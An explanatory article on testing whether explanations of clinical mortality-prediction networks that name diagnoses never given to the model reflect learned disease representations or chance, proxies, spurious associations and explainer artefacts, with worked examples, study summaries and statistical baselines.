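# When an explanation of a clinical AI model names diagnoses the model was never given: testing for learned reasoning or spurious association

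## The claim and what it would take to establish it

Clinical prediction models use data from a patient's electronic health record to estimate how likely the patient is to have some outcome, such as death in hospital. Many recent ones are neural networks with hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one patient scored higher than another. Researchers have therefore built separate methods that explain a prediction after the model has made it. Some of these explanations name diseases that the model never received as input. The model may sometimes have worked these diseases out from the data it did receive, but an explanation can also name them when it has not.

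A hypothetical network predicts death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory values. It receives no diagnoses, medication records or doctors' notes. For one patient, a 71-year-old woman, it estimates a 38% risk of dying in hospital, and the explanation for that estimate lists chronic kidney disease, heart failure and diabetes. All three are withheld diagnoses, meaning that they are in her record but were not in the model's input. Someone at the hospital has to judge whether the model has learned these diseases.

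### What the model receives and what the explanation adds

Networks of this kind are common in research. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) turned MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, into a benchmark of 42,276 stays. One of its four tasks is to predict, early in the stay, whether the patient will die in hospital. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used 28,626 stays from the same database, 14.1% of which ended in death. Its 135 input variables include drugs such as insulin. The hypothetical network has more restricted inputs, closer to those in *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction and Latent Prediction* (Krähenmann, Agostini and colleagues, 2026). That paper used an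 hourly grid of 50 laboratory tests and 10 bedside measurements, such as vital signs, and left out drugs because a treatment reflects what clinicians have already decided. In its MIMIC-IV data, from a Boston hospital, only 15.6% of the grid's cells hold a measurement.

During training, the network receives each patient's grid and a single label, died or survived, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to bring its predicted probabilities closer to those labels. This procedure does not directly reward the network for identifying kidney disease, though there are arguments that a network would learn to identify diseases as it learned to predict death well.

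Between the grid and the probability, the network computes many intermediate numbers. Those numbers, for one patient, are the hidden state, also called activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) writes the pipeline as x → h → y: input, hidden state, output. In a death predictor the last step is often a weighted sum, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + c)

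Here w is a list of learned weights, c is a constant and σ is the logistic function. In Krähenmann and colleagues' encoder, h is a list of 128 unlabeled numbers, so finding a diagnosis among them requires another tool.

A diagnosis code is a standard label for a disease, usually from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). N18, for instance, stands for chronic kidney disease. Hospitals record these codes largely for billing, so a recorded code is weaker evidence of disease than it seems. In *TWICE* (2026), which forecasts the course of intensive-care patients, the diagnoses for a stay carry the time of discharge, and the paper cautions that they show what was documented, not necessarily what occurred. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) points out that staff have more chances to record a diagnosis when a patient visits hospital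 more often. A missing code is therefore weak evidence that the patient lacks the disease.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction that a separate method or second model, called the explainer, produces after training. SHAP and LIME, two well-known explainers, estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that such scores describe how a model works, not what causes a disease. The scores also cannot produce the hypothetical list on their own, because chronic kidney disease was never an input. Something other than the death predictor has to turn creatinine values, or 128 unlabelled numbers, into the name of a disease.

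In recent work, a language model often names the diagnoses, because clinicians do not describe an illness as a ranked list of variables. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) aims to close that gap. Other explainers name codes that resemble the patient's diagnoses. In *xMICD* (2026), where the mortality model does receive diagnoses, explanations can point to Z66, the code for a do-not-resuscitate order. According to the paper, this means only that the patient's other diagnoses lie close to Z66 in the model's map of diseases, not that the patient has that code.

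### Four claims inside one

"The model has learned the diagnoses" runs together four claims, in rising order of strength:

1. The listed diagnoses match the patient's record.
2. The diagnoses are recoverable: the hidden state allows someone to predict them better than chance.
3. The prediction uses the diagnoses: altering the internal signal for one of them changes the predicted risk.
4. The model reasons with the diagnoses, whatever "reasons" turns out to require.

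An explanation can match a patient's diagnosis even when the diagnosis can't be recovered from the hidden state. This could happen if the explainer is a language model that writes "diabetes" for nearly every older patient with a raised glucose reading, and the death predictor has discarded whatever would separate diabetic patients from the rest because it did little for accuracy. The explanation would then be right about the woman in the example, even though her diabetes could not be recovered from the hidden state. Her case alone could not reveal this, because a match involves one patient and one list, while recoverability has to be tested across many patients. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the diagnosis from the hidden state, which needs many patients with the disease and many without it.

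Diagnoses can also be recoverable and idle. Shrink the hidden state to two numbers: s, for how acutely ill the patient is, and k, which runs high in people with chronic kidney disease. Let the prediction be

p = σ(2s − 3).

For the woman in the example, s = 1.25 and k = 0.9, so p = σ(−0.5), or 38%. A probe that reads k will find her kidney disease, but setting k to zero leaves p at 38% because k is not in the formula for p. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks, makes the general point that a readout can decode a property from a representation even when setting that property to any other value leaves the classifier's output unchanged.

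Real networks show the same gap. Krähenmann and colleagues trained their encoder without any outcome labels, by having it fill in masked measurements and predict the representation of a whole stay from part of it. A linear probe on the encoder then predicted 50 ICD categories with a mean AUROC of 0.777. (AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the diagnosis scores above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing.) Diagnoses were therefore recoverable from a network that had never learned to predict death. Logistic regression on the raw measurements reached 0.728, which suggests that much of the signal was already in the inputs.

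Whether a probe can recover a diagnosis from a model's hidden state does not settle whether the prediction uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from parts of the hidden state that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count there. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the prediction ignores the diagnosis, partly because recoverability depends on the probe. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* defines a property as decodable only relative to a family of readouts and a tolerated error, and a linear probe can miss what a nonlinear one finds.

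Nor does use amount to reasoning. Change the toy formula to

p = σ(2s + k − 3.9).

The woman's risk is still 38%, but setting k to zero now lowers it to 20%, so the prediction depends on the kidney signal. Few people would call this reasoning, though, because the formula only adds the signal to a total, in the same way whatever else is wrong with the patient.

A second difficulty is that an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the hidden state, can show that a component matters, but the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Here, k might track damaged kidneys, or it might equally mark patients from a ward that orders more kidney tests and has more deaths. Setting k to zero gives 20% in both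 cases.

### Three other sources of a match

An explanation can list the right diagnoses for three reasons besides learning. Some diseases are so common among older intensive-care patients that a list of the usual ones will often be right by chance. An input may be a proxy for the diagnosis, such as a drug given only for that disease. The explainer may also supply the disease from its own medical knowledge. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with strong clinical priors can write a fluent explanation from any source.

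Carriero and colleagues simulated a clear example of a proxy. In their 20,000 simulated hospital patients, diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads to an insulin prescription. They trained a model to predict kidney disease without including diabetes among its inputs. Insulin was the strongest predictor, although it has no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. An explainer that translated "insulin" into "diabetes" would be correct about most of these patients, but it would have found only the insulin prescription in the model.

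The hypothetical network receives no drug data, so it can't infer diagnoses from prescriptions, but it could still infer them from other clues, such as which tests a doctor orders and when. Those choices reflect what the doctor suspects, and Krähenmann and colleagues accept that their measurements reflect some of this clinical judgment even with treatments removed.

### Spurious associations and explainer artefacts

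A spurious association is a link that holds in the training data but breaks when the setting changes. A common example, repeated in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them and fails on a cow standing on sand. Some definitions emphasise causation instead. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) calls a correlation spurious when two things go together without a causal relation between them.

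The two definitions can classify the same medical correlation differently. Insulin does not cause kidney disease in the simulation, yet the link between them would hold in any hospital that treats diabetes the same way. Under the definition based on what happens when the setting changes, this link is a proxy and becomes spurious only if prescribing habits change. The model also assigns older patients a lower risk of kidney disease because its data cover only people in hospital, although age raises the risk in the full simulated population. Carriero and colleagues call this correlation spurious but still think it could be worth keeping in a model meant for similar hospitals.

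Heart failure in the running example could arise in this way. *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (2026) found that the representations in its intensive-care model fell into two groups. Admissions to the cardiovascular unit made up 97% of one group, and admissions to the medical unit made up 80% of the other. A probe could therefore guess heart failure fairly well from a hidden state that encodes only the type of unit. In a hospital with a single mixed unit, the unit type would no longer help predict heart failure, and a probe that had scored well might fall back towards 0.5. However, finding such a pattern in the data does not show that the model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, separates the spurious patterns in a training set from the subset that a trained model relies on.

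An artefact of the explainer is a different kind of fault. Suppose the language model writes "heart failure" for anyone with a fast pulse and low oxygen saturation. It would write the same words if it were given another patient's hidden state, or if the death predictor were replaced with a coin toss, so the words are not evidence for or against the predictor. A spurious association that the predictor relies on is a reason to retrain it or restrict where it runs, whereas an artefact is a reason to discard the explanation, which leaves the question about the predictor unanswered.

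Some published cases are harder to classify. Yeo and colleagues broke the hidden states of a model that predicts death into recurring patterns and had a language model label each one. The pattern labelled severe metabolic acidosis combines two measures of acid in the blood with a form of insulin, and patients who showed it had 5.5 times the odds of dying. The insulin may be there because diabetic patients arrive with worse acidosis, or it may be an accident of the training data. Yeo and colleagues say it is unknown which explanation is true, so inferring diabetes from the insulin in this pattern would be a guess.

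### The order of the checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. Comparing lists with records requires no access to the model's internals, while changing a hidden state requires full access. The order also has a logical basis. Failing any of the first three checks weakens the evidence that the model learned the diagnosis but does not show that it didn't, and only the last two test what the model does with the diagnosis.

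| Check | What failure does to the claim |
|---|---|
| Does the match beat chance? | The match stops counting as evidence. The model may still hold the diagnosis, but this list gives no reason to think so. |
| Did the inputs give the diagnosis away? | The diagnosis may be recoverable, but the model may have picked up a prescription or a testing habit and nothing more about the disease. |
| Did the explainer supply the diagnosis? | The explanation drops out as evidence about the model. Recoverability needs a fresh test with another method. |
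| Does the prediction depend on the diagnosis? | The claim shrinks to "recoverable". The explanation should not offer the diagnosis as a reason for the predicted risk. |
| Does that dependence amount to reasoning? | The claim stops at "used": the predicted risk moves with an internal signal for the diagnosis. |

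## Why a model might learn diagnoses it was not given

A disease can affect both what a laboratory measures and whether the patient survives. Chronic kidney disease raises creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, and it also makes death in hospital more likely. In a diagram, the disease sits in the middle with an arrow going each way:

laboratory values ← chronic kidney disease → death

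The network has to predict death from laboratory values. In this diagram, no arrow joins the two directly, so the values help only as evidence of the disease. Training the network to predict death should therefore push it towards inferring the disease, even if it is never given a diagnosis.

### From laboratory values to disease to risk

Some invented figures show how strong this argument can be. Suppose 20% of patients have chronic kidney disease, and 25% of them die, against 10% of everyone else. A certain pattern of laboratory values appears in 60% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. A patient with the pattern then has a 60% chance of having the disease, and a patient without the pattern has a 10% chance. If q(x) is the probability of kidney disease given the measurements x, the best possible estimate of the risk of death is

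p(x) = 0.25·q(x) + 0.10·(1 − q(x)) = 0.10 + 0.15·q(x)

The predicted risk of death is 19% with the pattern and 11.5% without it. Anyone who knows the death rates with and without kidney disease can reverse the formula to calculate the probability of kidney disease from a predicted risk. In this simplified example, a network that predicts death as well as possible has in effect computed that probability, however it works internally.

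Real measurements can also mean different things in different patients. A more general formula allows for that:

p(x) = r₁(x)·q(x) + r₀(x)·(1 − q(x))

Here r₁(x) is the death rate among patients with measurements x who have the disease, and r₀(x) is the rate among patients with the same measurements who don't. Take a creatinine of 3 mg/dL, roughly three times a normal level. This may be the usual value for someone with chronic kidney disease, but in someone whose kidneys worked well last week it means they are failing now. Suppose the death rate is 20% for patients with chronic disease and 40% for those without it. If the chance of chronic disease is 50%, the best estimate of the risk is 30%. Now suppose the creatinine has also held steady for two days and the patient is anaemic, as people with long-standing kidney disease often are. If these clues raise the chance of chronic disease to 90%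 and don't otherwise affect the risk, the estimate falls to 22%. A network that can tell chronic from acute kidney trouble will therefore predict deaths better than one that can't.

Missing data is another reason a network might learn to infer diseases. Most cells in an intensive-care grid are empty, and when a disease changes many variables together, a network that infers the disease can estimate what a missing test would have shown. Yeo and colleagues report a possible case, in which one pattern in their model gives weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, although none of the example stays for that pattern contains an NT-proBNP result. They think the network may have filled in the signal from other variables, but say that nobody can verify this directly from the clinical record.

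### When the gain disappears

Inferring a disease gives the network no new information, because the network infers it from measurements it already has. The inference is at most a convenient way to calculate the right risk, and a large enough network with enough data could learn another way. Even in the small world above, where the output reveals the probability of kidney disease, the formula doesn't imply that any single part of the hidden state represents that probability.

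Sometimes inferring the diagnosis does not improve the prediction. If r₁(x) and r₀(x) are equal, q(x) drops out of the general formula. This happens when the diagnosis adds no information about the outcome beyond what the measurements already provide. For example, a very high potassium level can stop the heart whether kidney disease or a drug caused it. The diagram then becomes a chain, disease → potassium → death, and a network that uses the potassium level can predict death equally well without inferring the disease.

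A model may also not need to tell diseases apart if a general measure of sickness predicts death just as well. Suppose heart failure, like kidney disease, raises the death rate from 10% to 25%, and no patient has both. A patient with a 60% chance of having one of the two then has a 19% risk of death, whichever disease is more likely. A network might still detect them separately, since they leave different traces in the blood, but training on deaths would not penalise it for merging them into a single signal for "seriously ill". An explainer could later translate that signal into either disease.

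Even where the gain exists, it can be tiny. In the first example, using the laboratory pattern lowers the average squared error of the predicted risk from 0.1131 to 0.1122, which is less than 1%. If only 2% of patients had kidney disease instead of 20%, the improvement would be about a fortieth as large. Training on deaths therefore most strongly favours learning diseases that are both common and deadly, and common diseases are also the easiest for an explainer to guess.

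The benefit of inferring a diagnosis should also differ among the three diseases listed in the running example. *Integrating deep learning CT-scan model, biological and clinical variables to predict severity* (Lassau, Ammari and colleagues, 2021) studied patients admitted with COVID-19 to two French hospitals. At the larger hospital, patients with chronic kidney disease had 2.39 times the odds of a severe course, meaning high-flow oxygen, ventilation or death. The odds ratios were 1.41 for heart disease and 1.32 for diabetes, but the data were also consistent with no association for either disease. These are raw associations in one infection, not adjusted for age, but they suggest that inferring the woman's kidney disease would help a network more than inferring her diabetes.

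The same study hints at how much a diagnosis adds once the blood tests are known. Lassau and colleagues built scores by adding one variable at a time until the predictions stopped improving much. Using only clinical and laboratory data, they kept ten variables, including both chronic kidney disease and urea, a blood marker of kidney function. When they also allowed findings from the radiologist's report, they kept six, including urea but not chronic kidney disease. Whether the diagnosis improved the predictions enough to be kept therefore depended on which other variables were available.

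Measurements may leave a model little need to infer diagnoses when it predicts in-hospital deaths in general. In *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025), laboratory results and vital signs drove the predictions of death, and a language model's summary mattered less than it did for predicting readmission. This evidence is indirect because the model also used diagnosis codes and the summary is not equivalent to an inferred disease.

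Training a network to predict death also rewards it for using signals other than disease. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) found that predictions improved when models used the pattern of measurements, such as when staff took them, as well as their values, though the improvement was less consistent when the hospital or recording system changed.

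### A COVID-19 network that read age and sex from lungs

Lassau and colleagues also seem at first to offer direct evidence that a network trained to predict an outcome learns other facts about the patient. Their CT model predicted a severe course of COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.76 in 150 patients held out from training. They then trained new classifiers to predict other properties of the patient from the numbers the network extracted from each scan.

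| Property | AUROC from the CT network's features |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.93 |
| More than a moderate extent of lung disease | 0.93 |
| Age over 60 | 0.88 |
| Ground-glass opacity (hazy areas of lung) | 0.80 |
| Crazy paving (haze crossed by thickened lines) | 0.78 |
| Oxygen saturation above 90% | 0.76 |

The researchers had blanked out everything outside the lungs, so the classifiers could use only the lungs to predict sex and age. Predictions based on the radiologists' findings scored only 0.57 for sex and 0.70 for age.

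The CT model combined two image networks, one already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and one trained on a million unlabelled CT slices from other datasets. The severity labels trained only a logistic regression on the networks' features, and the paper describes no step in which those labels changed the networks. The features would therefore have carried just as much information about age and sex if nobody had recorded which patients became severely ill.

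The result is therefore not evidence that predicting severity pushes a network to learn anything about the patient. Krähenmann and colleagues' encoder is a similar case, because it was not given outcomes either. General training on rich data can be enough to make such properties recoverable. Age and sex are also not diagnoses, and a radiologist can see the lung findings in the input.

### Networks trained to detect diseases

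Studies of electrocardiograms (ECGs) are much larger, and their results can look surprising because an ECG records only the heart's electrical activity. In *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram*, Hughes, Theurer and colleagues (2025) trained one network on 382,729 ECGs from Stanford and another on 538,091 from Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. At Stanford, the network detected chronic kidney disease and cirrhosis of the liver, each with an AUROC of 0.80, and sepsis with an AUROC of 0.84.

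The network was trained to predict diagnoses from input that contained none. Each ECG was labeled for 1,243 conditions, using diagnosis codes from within 30 days of the recording. Its results establish that an ECG contains traces of kidney and liver disease, but not that a network trained only on deaths would detect them.

In the same paper, Hughes and colleagues tested how well SEER, an existing ECG score for the long-term risk of cardiovascular death, could detect each disease on its own. On average, its AUROC was 0.094 lower than that of the network trained on diagnoses, and it never outperformed the network on a disease that the network detected with an AUROC above 0.75. So a risk score contains less information about particular diseases than a network can extract from the same signal. However, SEER's final score is one number, and its hidden state may contain more of this information.

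Training on separate labels did not make the network's outputs specific to each disease, either. Of 37 conditions outside the heart that the network detected well, 35 could be detected almost as accurately from its outputs for just four: respiratory failure, neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells), chronic liver disease and kidney failure. The output for respiratory failure detected sepsis as well as the output for sepsis did. Hughes and colleagues also fitted a simple formula for respiratory failure from five ECG measurements, including heart rate. It detected respiratory failure with an AUROC of 0.75 and shock with an AUROC of 0.80. A signal labelled "respiratory failure" may therefore be closer to a general sign of acute illness.

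The network also detected menstrual disorders, with an AUROC of 0.84. Age alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.82, and age combined with sex and other basic facts reached 0.92, so the network had probably learned to recognise younger women. An explanation that named a menstrual disorder would often match the record even if the network had found nothing wrong with the patient.

Other ECG research is more encouraging. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review by Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), describes a network trained to detect hearts that pump weakly. Some patients it flagged had normal heart function at the time but were more likely than others to develop weak pumping later. The review suggests that the network may have detected early disease, and so learned more than its labels recorded, though those labels were a measure of the same organ.

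### Diagnoses that an admission note leaves out

Text allows a sharper test because researchers can check whether a note mentions the disease. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021) turned discharge summaries from MIMIC-III into 48,745 simulated admission notes by keeping only the sections with information staff would know on arrival. They trained a language model to predict which of 1,266 groups of diagnosis codes the patient would have at discharge. Its AUROC was 87.10% for diagnoses the note mentioned and 82.35% for those it did not.

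The small drop shows that the model did more than copy diseases out of the text. Some unmentioned diseases may still have been easy to infer, since the notes list the drugs a patient was taking on admission. The records were also incomplete. Doctors reviewed 20 notes and found that 60% contained evidence of a diagnosis or procedure that had not been coded. For 85% of the notes, the model had made predictions that were missing from the record but that the doctors thought reasonable.

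As with the ECG networks, the model that produced the scores for mentioned and unmentioned diagnoses was trained to predict diagnoses. Van Aken and colleagues also trained a separate version to predict death, but its results give less support to the argument from prediction. It reached an AUROC of 84.04, while a simple method based on which words appear in the note reached 79.15, so plain verbal cues accounted for much of its success. Training also had not taught it to treat a temperature above 105°F as a sign of greater danger, even though this information was in the note and would have helped to predict death.

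### The pull of age and general illness

A network can learn a broad measure of illness even when it is given the diagnoses. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* used 13 years of Austrian hospital records covering 7.4 million patients. The researchers trained a network to recognise when two versions of a history, each with some codes and visits randomly removed, came from the same patient. The direction along which the resulting patient summaries differed most varied with age, the amount of disease and the use of hospital care.

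The summaries added little to the Elixhauser score, a standard weighted sum of 31 kinds of condition. When the researchers compared the two, with age and sex available to both models, the median gain in AUROC was 0.006 across 131 groups of diseases that patients might develop next. If a network given every hospital diagnosis organises patients mainly by age and general illness, one given only laboratory values could easily do the same.

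Further directions in the network's summaries, though, reflected different mixtures of disease, hospital use and mortality, so the study does not show that everything reduces to one scale. For mental disorders, the median gain was 0.030. The study also compared patients of similar age, sex and predicted risk from the Elixhauser model. Among patients the network's summaries assigned the most extra risk, 60.6% died in hospital or developed a second new group of diseases within five years, against 48.6% of those assigned the least. The high-risk patients had more earlier visits and a wider range of diagnoses. The network had therefore kept useful detail, but much of it concerned how quickly and how widely illness had built up.

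This evidence only partly applies to the running example. The Austrian network had diagnoses as input and was never trained on deaths, so it gives a reason to suspect that a mortality model contains a general-sickness signal, but it doesn't show that one does.

### Has anyone reported the case in question?

A direct test would need a model with no diagnoses in its input or training target, and an explanation that still named diagnoses correctly. No study in the table below meets all these conditions. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) looks for clinical concepts inside a health-record model, but the model's input includes diagnosis codes.

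| Study | What the model received | What it trained on | Were the diagnoses withheld from both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lassau and colleagues | CT scans of the lungs | Photographs and unlabelled CT slices; severity labels for the last step only | Yes for age, sex and lung findings, but these are not withheld diagnoses |
| Hughes and colleagues | ECGs | 1,243 diagnosis labels | No, they were the target |
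| van Aken and colleagues | Admission notes | Diagnosis codes at discharge | No, they were the target, and the notes mentioned many of them |
| *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* | Hospital diagnoses and their timing | Matching two versions of one patient's history | No, they were the input |
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Codes for diagnoses, laboratory tests and drugs | Predicting the next events in the record | No, they were in both |
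| Krähenmann and colleagues | Laboratory tests and bedside measurements | Filling in hidden parts of the same data | Yes, but a probe recovered them and no explanation listed them |
| Yeo and colleagues | Vital signs, laboratory tests and drugs | Death, readmission or a long stay; some models first learned to forecast the next two hours of data | Yes, but the study judged the disease names by their plausibility |

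The study by Yeo and colleagues is the closest to the running example. None of its input variables is a diagnosis code. Some of its models first learned to forecast a patient's next two hours of data, but the model with a pattern that a language model named "acute kidney injury with oliguria" (low urine output) was trained only to predict death. The language model wrote each name after seeing the pattern's main variables, its association with death and the raw measurements from example stays. Rising creatinine and falling urine output would suggest kidney injury to any medically informed reader, so the name may reflect those data as much as it reflects the mortality model.

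Four experienced clinicians rated a sample of 30 names on a five-point scale, and their average scores ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. The clinicians saw the same evidence as the language model, so their ratings measure whether a name suits the pattern, not whether the patients had that diagnosis in their records. Low ratings often went to names that specified a cause, such as cardiogenic shock (shock from a failing heart), when the variables were not enough to distinguish one kind of shock from another. The three diagnoses in the running example are equally specific, and testing them means comparing the lists with the records of many patients.

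## Comparing the listed diagnoses with chance

All three diagnoses in the hypothetical explanation are in the 71-year-old woman's record. How much that means depends on how common the diseases are among patients like her and on what the hospital counts as a match.

### Scoring a list against a record

Precision is the share of the listed diagnoses that appear in the record, and recall is the share of the recorded diagnoses that appear in the list. The woman's list of three has a precision of 100%. If her record contains 12 diagnoses, its recall is 3/12, or 25%. Twelve is realistic, since *MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 12 codes per admission in its dataset, which was built from MIMIC-IV. No list of three could reach a higher recall for her, so low recall may only mean that the list is short.

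Longer lists usually have higher recall but lower precision. In *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research*, Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) forecast the codes that patients would receive at their next hospital visit. On MIMIC-IV, going from the system's top ten predictions to its top twenty raised recall from 39% to 48% and lowered precision from 33% to 25%. A fair comparison between two explainers therefore needs lists of the same length.

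Pooling all diseases into one score can hide a model's poor performance on rare ones. Frick and colleagues therefore report both micro-F1 and macro-F1, where F1 combines precision and recall. Micro-F1 pools every diagnosis code, so common codes dominate, while macro-F1 gives each code equal weight. A very small language model trained on admission notes and their codes scored higher on micro-F1 than MedGemma-27B, a far larger medical model without that training (33.4 against 29.4), but lower on macro-F1 (3.5 against 7.6).

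The evaluator must also decide what counts as "heart failure". The main ICD-10 code is I50, but a patient whose heart failure comes with high blood pressure may have the code I11.0, I13.0 or I13.2. *Difference in outcome event coverage between insurance-based and hospital-based databases* counts all four as heart failure. If the evaluator accepts only I50, some correct lists will be marked wrong. Accepting any heart disease code would give credit to many lists that don't include heart failure.

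Frick and colleagues compare only the first three characters of each code. *EviCare* (2026) uses broader categories, 285 of them in MIMIC-III. With either choice, a code with a small error of detail can still match, and *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that most near misses by language models occur at the last levels of the ICD hierarchy. But broad categories make chance matches more likely. The evaluator should choose the matching rule before seeing any scores and apply it to the baselines too.

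### What a list of common diseases would score

Suppose an explainer gives every patient the same five diagnoses: hypertension, which 60% of patients have, chronic kidney disease (30%), heart failure (30%), chronic lung disease (25%) and diabetes (30%). The average patient has

0.60 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.75

of the five, so the expected precision is 1.75/5, or 35%. This holds even if the diseases tend to occur together. If another explainer reports a precision of 40% with lists of five, its gain over the constant list is five points, or one more correct diagnosis for every four patients.

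In a small study, even that gain could be due to chance. If the five diseases occurred independently, the constant list would score 40% or more in about one in eight samples of 25 patients. Real diseases tend to occur together in the same patients, which makes such high scores more common.

The easiest baseline to beat is a constant list, which gives the same diagnoses for every patient. It should contain the most common diseases in the test hospital, because any other list would make the explainer look better than it is.

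A list predicted from age and sex is harder to beat. The evaluator fits a simple model for each disease on data from other patients, then lists the five most probable diseases for each test patient. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) similarly fitted two simple models per disease to check whether demographics or use of health care could explain its main model's performance.

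Suppose half the patients in the worked example are over 65. The five common diagnoses have an average prevalence of 45% among these patients and 25% among younger ones. A different list, with diseases such as asthma and alcohol dependence, has a precision of 37% for the younger patients. Choosing between the two lists by age alone then gives an average precision of 41%, slightly better than the explainer's 40%.

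If the explainer is given earlier admissions, another baseline is to copy the old diagnoses forward, because chronic diseases stay on the record. *EviCare* accounts for this by separately scoring diagnoses that are new to the patient.

### The matched permutation

An explainer can also have habits that neither baseline captures, such as listing sepsis for most patients on one ward. A matched permutation allows for these habits by keeping the explainer's own lists and changing which patients they belong to. The procedure is:

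1. Fix the patients, the list length and the matching rule in advance. Use one admission per patient.
2. Sort the patients into groups alike in age, sex and ward, such as women aged 70 to 74 in medical intensive care. Leave out anyone who has no match, and report how many that is.
3. Compute the average precision, T = (1/n) Σ |Lᵢ ∩ Rᵢ| / |Lᵢ|, where Lᵢ is the list for patient i, Rᵢ is that patient's record and n is the number of patients.
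4. Shuffle the lists at random within each group and compute T again.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are 9,999 shuffled scores.
6. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the original, and call that number b. The p-value is (b + 1)/10,000.

Suppose the original score is 40%, the shuffled scores average 38%, and 120 of them reach 40%. The p-value is then 121/10,000, or about 0.012. Although this isn't the probability that the lists hold no information about individuals beyond age, sex and ward, it does mean that if they held none, a score this high would turn up about 1.2% of the time.

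The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect either. Here the gain specific to the patient is two points, or one more correct diagnosis for every ten patients. A study of 50,000 patients could produce a very small p-value for a much smaller gain, so the evaluator should report both the gain and the p-value. Shuffling identical lists changes nothing, so the constant list always has a p-value of 1 and can never pass this test.

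The shuffled lists score 38% on average and the age-based list scores 41%, even though the permutation is the stricter test. The age-based list scores higher because it contains only the most likely diseases, whereas the shuffled lists keep the explainer's unlikely guesses. In this example, the explainer's lists do contain some information about individual patients, but a doctor could guess the diagnoses slightly better from the patients' ages than from those lists.

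Loose matching can spoil the test. If one group contains everyone over 65, a 66-year-old may receive a list suited to a 90-year-old, and age again accounts for part of the gain. Also matching on predicted risk of death helps remove the effect of general severity of illness, but each added variable leaves fewer patients whose lists can be swapped.

A list that passes this test depends on the individual patient, but a language model that read the woman's creatinine results could produce such a list without using any information from the death predictor. A related test addresses that problem by swapping hidden states instead of finished lists.

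### Why rare diseases are more telling

Results for each disease show which diagnoses account for a gain over chance. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 patients have hypertension and 30 have cirrhosis. The explainer names hypertension for 500 patients, correctly for 315, when chance would give 300 correct. It names cirrhosis for 25 patients, correctly for six, when chance would give fewer than one.

Hypertension contributes 15 extra matches and cirrhosis only about five, but the cirrhosis result is much stronger evidence if it holds up in the matched permutation. Random naming would do as well on hypertension about 3% of the time, and on cirrhosis less than 0.01% of the time. The cirrhosis result might not hold up if, for instance, patients with cirrhosis are concentrated on one ward.

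Models also tend to do worst on rare diseases. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that assigns ICD codes to discharge summaries. Its micro-F1 was 0.656 for common codes and 0.227 for codes with at most 100 training examples. An explainer could have a similar weakness, and an average over all diseases would not reveal it.

### Diseases missing from the record

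So far the record has served as the truth, but it often omits diseases. Daskivich and colleagues (2018), in *Electronic Health Record Problem Lists*, studied 1,596 men with prostate cancer at two veterans' medical centres in California. They compared each man's problem list, which clinicians update by hand, with his full notes. The problem lists included diabetes for only 46% of the men whose notes showed it, heart failure for 23% and heart attack for 8%. The lists rarely included diseases that the notes did not support, with specificity above 94% for every condition.

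Suppose an explainer named diabetes for exactly the men who had it. Scored against those problem lists, its precision for diabetes would be 46%.

These men received their cancer diagnoses between 1998 and 2004, but recent studies also find large gaps, especially for kidney disease. In *Uncoded chronic kidney disease prevalence in secondary care*, Dolan, Anand and colleagues (2025) audited a hospital ward in Rochdale, England. Of 482 patients with chronic kidney disease, 283 had no code for it when they arrived, and the hospital added one for only 19. Some of the 283 may have had only a temporary loss of kidney function, since 129 of the 482 had a single measurement. But in larger populations, *Differences in chronic kidney disease management based on identification and diagnosis* found no diagnosis for 61% of 20,488 people in a Swedish region who met the criteria, and *The Underdiagnosis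 of Chronic Kidney Disease* found none for 53% of 113,996 patients in Germany.

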